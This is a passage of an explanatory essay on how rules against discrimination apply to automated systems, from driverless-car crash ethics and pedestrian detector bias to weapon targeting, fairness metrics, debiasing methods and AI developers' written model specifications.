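In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission to write ethical rules for automated driving. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and managers from two car companies. Rule 9 of its report (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017) strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. Under this rule, a car may not choose between Lin's pedestrians by age.

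The German parliament wrote a similar rule into law in 2021. Section 1e of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the Road Traffic Act, requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The explanatory notes in the government's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), give the commission's features as examples. Because these are only examples, the ban presumably covers race and religion too.

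According to *Top priority*, an article on a Slovak law faculty's blog, the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) forbids automated driving systems from valuing lives differently by age, gender, ethnicity or disability. It also forbids them from ranking the lives of people outside the car below those of its passengers.

The German rule is less clear about numbers. Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". These statements seem to conflict, since a car that hits one person to avoid hitting three appears to offset victims.

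The commission's answer depends on when the choice is made. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane, because the state may not sacrifice identifiable innocent people to save others. A programmer, however, doesn't know who the victims will be. If the program lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of the person the car eventually hits. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which may harm a few people nobody can identify in advance.

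The condition that everyone's risk must fall equally is hard to meet. Suppose that in 100 emergencies a car has to hit either one person walking alone or a group of three. If it chooses at random, it hits about 50 lone walkers and 150 people in groups. If it always hits the smaller number, it hits 100 lone walkers. The number of victims falls by half, but the risk to lone walkers doubles. That may be acceptable if everybody walks alone about equally often. But if old people walk alone more often than parents do, the program moves risk onto the old without measuring anyone's age.

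The commission did not agree on every such case. It rejected sacrificing one person to save several, but thought it might be reasonable to minimise deaths when everyone involved is already in imminent danger. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who served on the commission, says in TUM's *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies* that the severity of injuries also matters, so a car should not kill one person to avoid grazing several.

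Protecting a car's passengers can also conflict with Rule 9, which says that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't. Lütge discusses a child who appears in front of a car on a cliff road, and says that programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car can only brake as hard as possible. This may be the best available policy, but if the car can't stop in time, the child dies and the person who chose to travel by car survives.

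### The Moral Machine

The German rule conflicts with what many people say they would want. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, describes a website where visitors chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Each session had 13 dilemmas. The groups could differ in nine ways, including their number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The site was available in ten languages and collected almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

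Because the site varied these features at random, the researchers could estimate each one's effect separately. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Only the preferences for saving humans over animals and for saving more lives were similarly strong. Visitors also favoured women over men, but much less strongly. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries and stronger in a mostly Latin American one.

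One argument for letting these preferences count is that the public has to share the road with the cars. Awad and colleagues do not think policymakers must follow public opinion, but they warn that a government that gives children no special status may struggle to justify that choice after a child dies. If voters may decide speed limits, which also affect who gets killed, it is not obvious why they may not decide whom the cars should spare.

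Favouring the young has a better justification than its popularity. Everyone who is old was once young, so a rule that protects people more when they are young could improve everyone's chance of a long life. This argument doesn't apply to sex or race, which don't change for most people. British law already makes an exception for age in its rules on direct discrimination. However, people who are already 80 when the rule begins would be less protected without ever having benefited from it.

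The experiment is poor evidence of what people think a car should do. Visitors had to choose a group, and could not say that the car should ignore age or sex. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered people that option in a 2020 study, most of them took it. The visitors were also volunteers rather than a representative sample, and those who gave their details were mostly men with a university education in their twenties and thirties.

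Even a perfect survey would leave a moral problem. Visitors preferred to spare executives over homeless people, and spared criminals less often than dogs. Anyone who thinks the age preference should count because it is popular has to explain why these other preferences should not. In *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, Moura (2022) makes a related objection on behalf of disabled people, that minorities' rights need separate protection if majority opinion determines how a car behaves. This seems right, especially for sex and disability, where the argument about a whole lifetime is not available.

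The German law professor Antje von Ungern-Sternberg warns in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (2020) that permitting algorithms to decide between lives could look like official approval of the idea that some lives are worth more than others. A frightened driver who swerves towards an old man sends no such message, because he has had no time to adopt a policy, whereas a manufacturer has years to think about its decision and applies it to every car it sells.

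### A car that knows only "pedestrian"

A developer can satisfy the German ban without teaching the car anything about age. Suppose that the planner, the software that picks the path, gives each possible path a cost:

C(path) = Σᵢ pᵢ(path) × w

Here pᵢ is the estimated chance that the path leads to hitting person i, and w is the penalty for hitting someone. If w is the same for everyone, the planner gives no weight to age, sex or race. It can follow the rule perfectly with only the label "pedestrian".

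But the planner can only count people the detector finds. If the detector misses a child, the planner treats the chance of hitting her as zero. How often detectors miss people therefore matters as much as w.

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, measured this rate for eight commonly studied detectors. They used 8,311 street images from four datasets, most of them European. They labelled the pedestrians' apparent sex and age by hand and used existing skin-tone labels from one dataset. They left out pedestrians who were less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden. They counted a pedestrian as detected if the box the detector drew overlapped sufficiently with the correct one.

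The latest version of the study, which has the title *Bias Behind the Wheel*, finds a large difference by age:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 |

Detectors missed children significantly more often than adults in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. On average, they detected 56% of children and 76% of adults. A planner that worked from a single image would therefore, in effect, give hitting a child about three-quarters of the weight of hitting an adult on average, even though its formula values them equally.

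The size of the gap is a bad guide to which detector is safest. CSP has the smallest gap in the table but misses half of the children, while Faster R-CNN has a larger gap but misses only about a quarter of them. If a regulator required manufacturers only to close the gap, the resulting cars might be worse for everyone, just as the berry-picking agents became more equal by collecting less.

Li and colleagues think the main reason children are harder to detect is probably their size, since small objects in an image are hard to detect. As a rough estimate, a detector that needs people to reach a certain height in the image, and first finds a 1.75-metre adult at 50 metres, will first find a 1.10-metre child at about 31 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers the difference in 1.3 seconds.

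The study's findings on skin tone changed between versions. The first version reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones, and its title featured this finding. In the latest version, detectors missed light-skinned pedestrians 0.4 points more often on average, which is not a significant difference. Three individual detectors do show a significant difference, and all three miss light-skinned pedestrians more often. Citing the study as evidence that self-driving cars endanger Black pedestrians therefore relies on a result that the researchers have since replaced.

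This comparison does not prove that skin tone makes no difference, because it uses only 789 dark-skinned pedestrians from one dataset. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) examined which pedestrians detection systems detect less reliably, and Moura cites earlier work that found detectors more precise for people with lighter skin.

By day, the detectors missed women and men at similar rates. At night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. The gap between children and adults also widened at night, to 25 percentage points. The estimates for children are much less certain than those for adults, because only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children, and the night-only dataset had only 68 children.

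These are research models, not the software in any particular car. A real car takes many images a second and may also use radar and laser sensors, so a miss in one image is usually harmless. Misses tend to repeat, however, because a child who is too small to detect in one image will probably be too small in the next. If misses were independent, a detector with the average rates would miss the same child five times in a row only 1.6% of the time, and the same adult less than 0.1% of the time. Newer detectors may also have narrowed the gap. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) covers the effects of pose and of being partly hidden, which could matter a good deal for a child who steps out between parked cars.

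Disabled people may be at a similar disadvantage, but the evidence is thinner. Moura describes a researcher who tested a model on images of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The model did not recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should drive through the junction. Moura calls this evidence anecdotal. Data on disabled pedestrians are scarce, and collecting more could expose people to surveillance.

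A detector that misses children probably does not break the German ban, which applies to systems that provide for weighting by personal characteristics. Nobody has provided for that here. The nearest comparison in anti-discrimination law is indirect discrimination. But the same section of the Road Traffic Act requires the car to be designed to avoid and reduce harm, and a manufacturer that knows its cars overlook children would have trouble meeting that duty. Regulators could ask for separate detection rates for children and adults before they approve a car. They already have an occasion to do so, because a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, with common safety requirements and a shared method of checking them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

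The planner's formula can also reintroduce age through a proxy. Lin points out that a car designed to protect its own passengers would do best to hit the lightest object available, which in his example is the girl. The car could select her by estimated weight without classifying her as a child. A car designed to minimise deaths would instead steer away from whoever is least likely to survive. In Lin's example, a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists would hit the one wearing a helmet, penalising him for being careful. If the car estimated survival from age or disability instead, it would make a distinction that rule 9 forbids, even though its purpose was to save lives.

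### Slowing down for children

The German rule against discrimination allows a car to slow down when a child is playing near the road, as a careful human driver would. The rule applies only once danger to life is unavoidable, and slowing down is meant to prevent that danger. The commission's rule 5 also calls for defensive driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

German traffic law also requires drivers to take special care around children, older people and people who need help, particularly by slowing down and being ready to brake. Driverless cars must follow the same rules, so a car that cannot tell a child from an adult may comply with the ban on weighting lives but still violate this duty near a school.

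Extra caution around a child also doesn't imply that the child's life is worth more. Suppose that a child by the road has a 1 in 1,000 chance of running out and an adult has a 1 in 5,000 chance. In the formula above, p is five times as large for the child, so a planner that uses the same w for both will still give the child more room. The car uses age to predict behaviour, as insurers used sex to predict accidents, but a pedestrian loses nothing by getting more room than she needed.

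Extra caution around one person is harder to justify when it moves risk onto someone else. On a narrow street with a child on the left and an old man on the right, the car can give the child more room only by driving closer to the man. If it also slows down, both may be safer than they would have been with an ordinary driver. If it keeps its speed, it trades a little of the man's safety for the child's because of their ages, long before any emergency. The trade seems defensible because it reduces the total chance of a collision, but the German ban doesn't cover it.

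The developer must let the car use a "child" attribute to drive carefully, but not to choose a victim. The car may therefore consider age only until an accident becomes unavoidable. That moment is hard to identify, because a planner recalculates the car's path many times a second and nothing in the street marks the change. Someone has to define it, for instance as the point at which every available path has more than a certain chance of killing somebody.

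### Sex and age as signs of a combatant

Unlike a self-driving car, which should avoid hitting anyone, a weapon is meant to hit some people and not others. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish combatants, and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, from everyone else. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. If it could classify people only as "person", it would treat the sexes and all age groups alike, but it would be plainly unlawful because it could not make the required distinction.

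Fighters often wear no uniform, so armies look for other signs, and sex and age are among the easiest to see. Soldiers did this long before they had software to help. At Srebrenica in 1995, Bosnian Serb forces separated the men and older boys from the women and small children, and killed about 8,000 men and boys. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the US government's method of counting drone-strike casualties treated all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. The political scientist Charli Carpenter has argued that calling "women and children" the innocent victims of war substitutes sex and age for the legal distinction between civilians and combatants, and leaves civilian men with less protection.

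Sex and age are weak evidence that someone is a fighter, even where every fighter is a man. If a town of 10,000 people has 100 fighters, all among its 2,500 men aged 16 to 55, a man of that age has a 4% chance of being a fighter, compared with 1% for a resident chosen at random. A weapon that fired on men of that age would be wrong 96% of the time. Elsewhere, it would also miss women who fight, such as those in the Kurdish women's units that fought Islamic State in Syria.

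An autonomous weapon could more plausibly use sex to rule people out as targets. In 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that Israeli officers used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Officers told the magazine that they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was male. They reasoned that a woman's name had to be a mistake because the armed groups had no women fighters. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. As the officers described it, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, since people approved the strikes, but an autonomous weapon could easily include the same check.

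Suppose such a program marks 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them, of whom 20 are women. The check removes the 20 women and leaves 80 civilian men on the list. This saves 20 lives and leaves the men no worse off than they would be without the check. But it finds none of the mistakes about men. If officers treat it as sufficient, a civilian man, because of his sex, gets no real check.

The rules on targeting offer a stronger legal objection to this than anti-discrimination rules do. Under the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, and a 4% chance that the man is a fighter leaves a great deal of doubt. The conventions and the protocol also forbid adverse distinctions by sex, race and religion, but mainly in the treatment of people who are in an enemy's hands or no longer fighting.

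Deleting sex and age from a target profile would not be enough, because a model can still discriminate through features that correlate with them. If analysts have labelled dead men as fighters and dead women as civilians, a model trained on their records can learn to associate height, clothing or gait with being a fighter. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by Laura Bruun and Marta Bo of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examines how such bias can undermine the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. These errors are hard for developers to detect, because after a strike there may be nobody left who can say whether the target was a fighter. Errors in lending are easier to detect because a bank eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid.

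The case for letting a weapon consider a protected characteristic is perhaps strongest for age. A rule never to fire on someone who appears to be a child would save lives, although armed groups recruit children and might recruit more if they knew about the rule. The rule would also protect a small 16-year-old better than a tall 13-year-old, because the sensor measures appearance, not age.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would remove the need to write a profile of a human target. Supporters of such weapons can reply that soldiers rely on the same crude cues, and that engineers can at least test a machine's error rates for men and women before anyone uses it. The point about testing is fair, but testing requires reliable records of who was a combatant, which armies often lack. The ban also would not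 stop people from using sex as a cue themselves, as they did in the check described in the *+972* account.

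## Ways to write the constraint into a system

Developers of lending and hiring systems have to turn the law's prohibition into a specification. Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, give a flawed example in which a loan system must treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". Developers can't test a program against this requirement because it doesn't specify whether fairness concerns approvals or errors, and "financial background" might mean income, which a lender has to consider, or address, which can reveal race.

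One proposal is that a usable requirement should specify four things: whom it protects, which characteristics must not affect the decision, which attributes the system may use even if they disadvantage a group (an examiner may refuse blind people a driving test), and which measure of fairness applies. Choosing the measure is the hardest part because the measures conflict with one another.

### Eighty places and two hundred applicants

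Suppose an employer has 80 places and two groups of 100 applicants. In the first group 50 people are qualified, in the second 30, and the employer can tell exactly who they are. If it accepts those 80 people, it satisfies equal opportunity. But it accepts 50% of one group and 30% of the other, a ratio of 0.6, well below the US regulators' four-fifths mark. To reach demographic parity with the same number of places, it must accept 40 people from each group:

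| Rule | Accepted from each group | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the qualified | 50 and 30 | 0 | 0 |
| A ratio of at least four-fifths | 44 and 36 | 6 | 6 |
| Demographic parity | 40 and 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Parity and equal opportunity | 40 and 40 | 16 | 16 |

Parity alone violates equal opportunity because it accepts 80% of the qualified people in the first group and all of those in the second. The last rule satisfies both measures by accepting 80% of the qualified people in each group. To do so, it rejects six qualified members of the second group and accepts six unqualified members of that group instead, which is hard to defend.

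Real employers can't identify qualified people exactly, and their errors create a further conflict. Suppose that in both groups the employer accepts 80% of the qualified people, and 80% of the people it accepts are qualified. In the first group, it accepts 40 of the 50 qualified people and 10 of the 50 unqualified people (20%). In the second, it accepts 24 of the 30 qualified people and 6 of the 70 unqualified people (8.6%).

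Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) shows that this is unavoidable. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of qualified people who are accepted, and v the share of accepted people who are qualified. The share of unqualified people who get in is then

[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t

If t and v are the same in both groups but p differs, this share must differ too, unless the employer accepts no unqualified people.

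Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They start from three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified. Qualified people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should unqualified people. Call these two averages s₁ and s₀. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its share of qualified people, which gives two equations here:

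0.5s₁ + 0.5s₀ = 0.5

0.3s₁ + 0.7s₀ = 0.3

The only solution is s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, which is perfect prediction. Unless the groups have equal shares of qualified people, no imperfect score can meet all three conditions.

These results explain much of the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica found that 44.9% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated higher-risk, compared with 23.5% of the white ones. The developer replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. If the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ, an imperfect program generally cannot pass both tests.

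Some measures may still be better than others. The proofs assume the records are accurate, but records of reoffending show only arrests or charges. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in p comes from policing, and a program calibrated to those records is not calibrated to actual reoffending.

### What the engineer has to know

Once an employer has chosen a measure, its engineers have several ways to pursue it. They differ a good deal in how much information they require about people's characteristics:

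| Method | While building the system | For each new applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the attribute out | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strip related information from the inputs | Everyone's characteristic | The characteristic, in some versions |
| Use the attribute in training only | Everyone's characteristic | Nothing |
| Add a penalty for unequal rates | Everyone's characteristic | Nothing, unless the model takes the attribute as an input |
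| Set thresholds by group | Everyone's characteristic | The characteristic |
| State the rule in words | Nothing | Nothing |
| Edit the model's internal representation | Labels for some example texts, which can be invented | Nothing |

An engineer who wants to check the results by group will need people's characteristics under every method, including those that otherwise require nothing.

### Removing information

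Leaving the attribute out guarantees that two people whose records differ only in that attribute get the same decision, but it does not stop the system from using proxies for it. Ramadan and colleagues recall that in 2016 Amazon's delivery software excluded some Black neighbourhoods in the US from a free-delivery service, although it did not use customers' ethnicity.

The attribute can also affect a decision through another program's output. A bank may lawfully use nationality and place of birth to score customers for the risk of money laundering. If a second program uses that score to set credit limits, nationality affects the limits, even though the second program has no column for it. Its developers may not realise this if another team built the first program.

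A more thorough engineer can try to remove everything in the inputs that reveals the characteristic. One technique replaces each value with the person's rank within their own group. A woman whose career break was longer than 60% of women's and a man whose break was longer than 60% of men's would then get the same value. If the new inputs, taken together, are statistically independent of the characteristic, every model that uses only those inputs satisfies demographic parity.

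It is difficult to ensure that inputs don't reveal a protected characteristic when combined, because they can do so even if none reveals it alone. Suppose an application has two yes-or-no questions, and half of the women and half of the men answer "yes" to each. Neither answer alone helps predict an applicant's sex. But if women always give the same answer to both questions and men always give different answers, the two answers together reveal every applicant's sex. An engineer who checked one column at a time would miss this.

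The method also has to remove some useful information whenever the groups really differ. In the example of the 80 places, qualified people are more common in the first group, so being qualified is a clue to someone's group. Inputs that contain no such clues cannot identify exactly who is qualified.

### Hiding the attribute only at decision time

A compromise is to use the attribute in training and withhold it afterwards. The training program is given each past applicant's sex and searches for a formula that predicts well and treats the sexes equally on average, but the finished formula cannot take sex as an input. The employer gets more equal results and can still say that its model is blind to sex.

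*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) argues that this compromise is worse than using the attribute openly. It begins with the case in which the other inputs x completely determine the attribute z, so that z = g(x) for some function g. Any rule f(x, z) that treats the sexes differently can then be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which uses only x. The model makes the same decisions but now passes an inspection of its inputs.

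Usually the inputs reveal the attribute only in part, and then the model treats people according to how typical of their group they look. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. The imaginary employer had hired only on experience, and men averaged 11 years while women averaged 5. Women also had longer hair, which the employer had ignored. When a training program had to equalise the hiring rates without using sex in the final formula, it gave credit for long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience lost jobs they would have got under the old rule, and some long-haired men with less experience were hired.

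The same thing happened in real data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so Lipton and colleagues created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. They then trained one model without a fairness constraint and one with it. The constraint turned 43 predicted admissions into rejections. Five of those applicants were women whose other details the model associated with men.

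Their last argument is about accuracy when an employer has fixed the share of each group it will hire. The most accurate way to fill the places is to hire the people in each group who are most likely to be qualified. Any other rule with the same shares must pass over someone for a less likely candidate from the same group, so a model that isn't given group membership can at best be equally accurate.

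Lipton and colleagues tested this on five public datasets. The table gives the ratio between the two groups' rates of positive predictions, where 100% is parity. The thresholds in the last column differ by group, and they are set to be as accurate as the model in the column before:

| What the model predicts | Characteristic | No constraint | Attribute in training only | Thresholds by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
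| High income | Sex | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to a bank's marketing | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | Sex | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee departures | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer departures | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |

In two of the five cases, hiding the attribute at decision time made the ratio worse than it was with no constraint. On credit cards, it also reduced accuracy from 82% to 74%. Some of this reflects the particular training method, which was only approximate, as Lipton and colleagues acknowledge. But the accuracy argument applies to every method that hides the attribute at decision time.

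The argument assumes that the model's probabilities are right. If they reflect past managers' prejudices, losing some accuracy may do no harm. Withholding the attribute also means that applicants don't have to state their race or religion, and many engineers adopted the method because they thought the law left them no other choice. But none of this helps the short-haired woman. It also doesn't remove the incentive, identified by Lipton and colleagues, to add inputs that predict sex but are irrelevant to the job, because these make it easier to equalise the rates.

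A later paper that Lipton co-wrote, *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), raises a concern about long-term effects. In the admissions data, the constraint favours applicants to fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and disadvantages applicants to fields with more men, such as machine learning. A woman who applies to study machine learning is therefore penalised for entering a field with few women, so the constraint may reinforce the segregation that helped cause the problem.

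### A penalty for unequal rates

To the error that training minimises, an engineer can add a term that grows with the gap between the groups (θ stands for the model's weights):

minimise Error(θ) + λ × |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)|

λ sets how much error the engineer will accept to reduce the gap. Fair-PPO, the method for the berry-picking agents, applies this kind of penalty to rewards. Engineers often use such a penalty to train the blind models that Lipton and colleagues criticise, but a model trained with a penalty can also take the attribute as an input.

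Raising λ can have no effect until it passes a threshold. In the example of the 80 places, accepting exactly the qualified people gives an error of zero and a gap of 0.2. Each mistake adds 0.005 to the error rate, because there are 200 applicants, and can reduce the gap by 0.01. If λ is below 0.5, a mistake adds more to the error than it takes off the penalty, so the penalty changes nothing. If λ is above 0.5, every mistake that narrows the gap is worth making, and the program keeps making them until it reaches parity. With real data the change is usually more gradual, because the model can reclassify borderline applicants with little increase in error. Engineers still cannot predict the gap from λ alone, so they have to try several values and measure the results.

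A tiny change in the weights usually changes no decisions, so the training program gets no indication of which way to adjust them. Engineers therefore tend to penalise differences in the groups' average scores instead of differences in decisions, but groups with equal averages can still be accepted at different rates. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.6, while half of the other group scores 0.8 and half scores 0.4. Both averages are 0.6, so there is no penalty. With a threshold of 0.7, the employer accepts nobody from the first group and half of the second.

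An engineer can replace the penalty with a limit, such as a maximum gap of two percentage points. A limit is easier to explain to a regulator, but it applies only to the training records. The gap among new applicants may be larger, especially if one group is small.

### Penalties in reward models

Many language models learn from scores, although they don't usually produce approval rates that an engineer could penalise. In a common form of training, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The language model then learns to write responses that score well. If the people who made the comparisons were prejudiced, or came mostly from one group, the reward model can pass their biases on to the language model.

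Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, build a limit on group differences into the reward model. The method, FARO, solves

min over φ, max over λ ≥ 0:  L(φ) + λ · C(φ)

Here φ stands for the reward model's weights, L measures how badly the model predicts people's preferences, and C measures how far the differences between groups exceed the limits. The program sets λ instead of the engineer, raising it while a limit is exceeded and lowering it once the differences fall below the limits.

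Choi and colleagues use familiar terms in somewhat unfamiliar ways. They define demographic parity as an equal average probability, across groups, that the reward model prefers the response people preferred. If the groups are men and women who compared responses, the model has to match the women's choices as reliably as the men's. That seems a sensible goal, but it is closer to equal accuracy than to equal hiring rates. Their "counterfactual fairness" compares groups within a permitted category, such as an age band, and has no causal model like the one used for Anna's career break.

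A test on US employment data illustrates the conflict between measures. The version of FARO that limits differences in demographic parity reduced that gap from 3.7 percentage points to 0.7, but the gap in equalised odds, which compares error rates among both qualified and unqualified people, stayed at about 11 points. Another version reduced the equalised odds gap to about 7 points. These estimates are noisy but consistent with the mathematics.

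Choi and colleagues then trained reward models on top of three small language models and tested them on questions that can prompt stereotyped answers, such as whether Alice or Bob is better at maths, when the right answer is that nobody can tell. With Google's Gemma-2-2b, the demographic-parity version reduced a standard bias score from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy on those questions fell by less than one point. The score fell less with the other two models, from about 12 to 9 and from 11 to 9.

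The experiments compared the results with those of the original language models rather than those of ordinary reward models trained on the same preferences, so some of the improvement may come from the preferences and not the fairness limits. The paper also gives a proof that fairness carries over when a language model trains on the scores, but the experiments only used the reward models to pick answers, which is a much easier test of that claim.

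It is also unclear how unfair existing reward models are. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, gave eight of them 16,000 scientific abstracts from eight fields. All eight models scored some fields significantly higher than others. Song and colleagues treat this as unfairness towards occupational groups, assuming that the abstracts were equally good in every field. But economists are not a protected group, and with 2,000 abstracts per field, even a trivial difference in writing style could be statistically significant. The study shows how to look for gaps when different groups ask different questions, but it provides little evidence about race or sex.

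### Different thresholds for different groups

An engineer can also leave the model unchanged and change how the employer uses its scores, for instance by interviewing men who score at least 0.70 and women who score at least 0.62. Separate thresholds can achieve any chosen ratio of acceptance rates almost exactly on the data used to set them. They also keep the order within each group, so no woman loses her place to a lower-scoring woman. The employer can require that nobody in the disadvantaged group does worse than before.

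Lipton and colleagues describe a simple procedure for finding the thresholds. It starts with the most accurate decisions and lists every change that would narrow the gap, such as accepting a rejected woman or rejecting an accepted man. It ranks the changes by how much they narrow the gap for each unit of accuracy lost, and makes them in that order until the ratio is high enough. On the admissions data, the procedure reached a ratio of 78.3% with the same accuracy as the blind model, whose ratio was 77.6%. It could raise the ratio to nearly 100% while losing less than one further percentage point of accuracy.

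The disadvantage of separate thresholds is that a man who scores 0.68 can be turned down while a woman who scores 0.63 is invited to an interview. Supporters can answer that the blind model also improved some people's chances at the expense of others', based on hair length. With separate thresholds, policymakers can at least see the two numbers and argue about them. Often, though, the decision depends on whether the law lets an employer use them.

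Thresholds depend on accurate scores. If a model underrates women with unusual careers and overrates other women, a lower threshold for all women admits more of the overrated women and may still exclude the underrated ones. Choi and colleagues make the same general criticism, that moving a threshold cannot correct the underlying probabilities. The method is also harder to use when an employer wants to equalise results across race, sex and age together, because a small group such as Hispanic women over 50 may have too few past applicants to set a reliable threshold.

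Equal rates may not be the right target. Lipton and colleagues note that Asian students in the US are both over-represented in higher education and discriminated against. A university that set admission thresholds to match each group's share of the population would raise the threshold for Asian applicants and add to the discrimination.

### Rules in words

Developers of language models write down how they want the models to behave and train them accordingly. Anthropic (2023) published a list of principles that includes an instruction to choose the response that most respects, among other rights, "fair treatment, and protection against discrimination". A model can use such a principle to choose between two responses, and its choices can replace people's choices in training a reward model. But the principle does not settle the case of the 80 places, because supporters of either measure could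 say that theirs is the one that respects fair treatment.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) replaced short principles with a long description of the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. Businesses can build products with Claude, but whatever they instruct, it should refuse to help them act illegally against users, including through illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics. Claude should also weigh fairness and equality, among other values, when a request might cause harm.

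The content of the first rule depends on the law, so it varies between countries and sectors. The rule also protects only users, which excludes people whose CVs an employer gives to Claude. They have to rely on the more general values.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version had one rule headed "Uphold fairness" and another against hateful content directed at protected groups. The fairness heading doesn't mention legality, so it could cover unfair treatment that no law forbids, but it also gives less guidance on what counts as unfair.

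In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Fairness is not among them. Care is perhaps the closest, since *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes it as including attention to the circumstances of the people affected and respect for social and professional norms. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, which teach a model little about difficult cases. If the same is true of the examples on discrimination, they may tell a model not to reject Black applicants outright, which hardly needs saying, but give it little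 help with harder questions, such as whether a shop may forbid a hijab.

Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Anthropic warns on its web page for the constitution that Claude might not always live up to it. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters.

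*SpecEval* (2025) proposes a way to check whether a model follows its developer's written rules. A program splits the document into separate statements, writes prompts that test each one, and has a model judge whether the responses comply. The judge can be the developer's own model, on the reasoning that a company's models should at least satisfy its rules when its own models do the judging. This is a useful minimum, but it could miss discrimination, because a model that rates a group lower without showing it in the text may also fail to notice this bias as a judge. Each response may look reasonable on its own, and the bias may appear only when an auditor compares hundreds of them.

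### Instructions in a realistic hiring task

An employer can also put the rule in the prompt. Tamkin and colleagues found that such instructions greatly reduced the differences between groups in Claude 2.0's decisions, but their prompts were short and artificial. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether the instructions still worked when a prompt looked more like real recruitment.

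One study used about 110 real CVs from people in information technology and changed only the names and pronouns, so that each applicant appeared to be Black or white and male or female. Eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided whom to interview. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal, and another explicitly prohibited both favouring and penalising disadvantaged groups.

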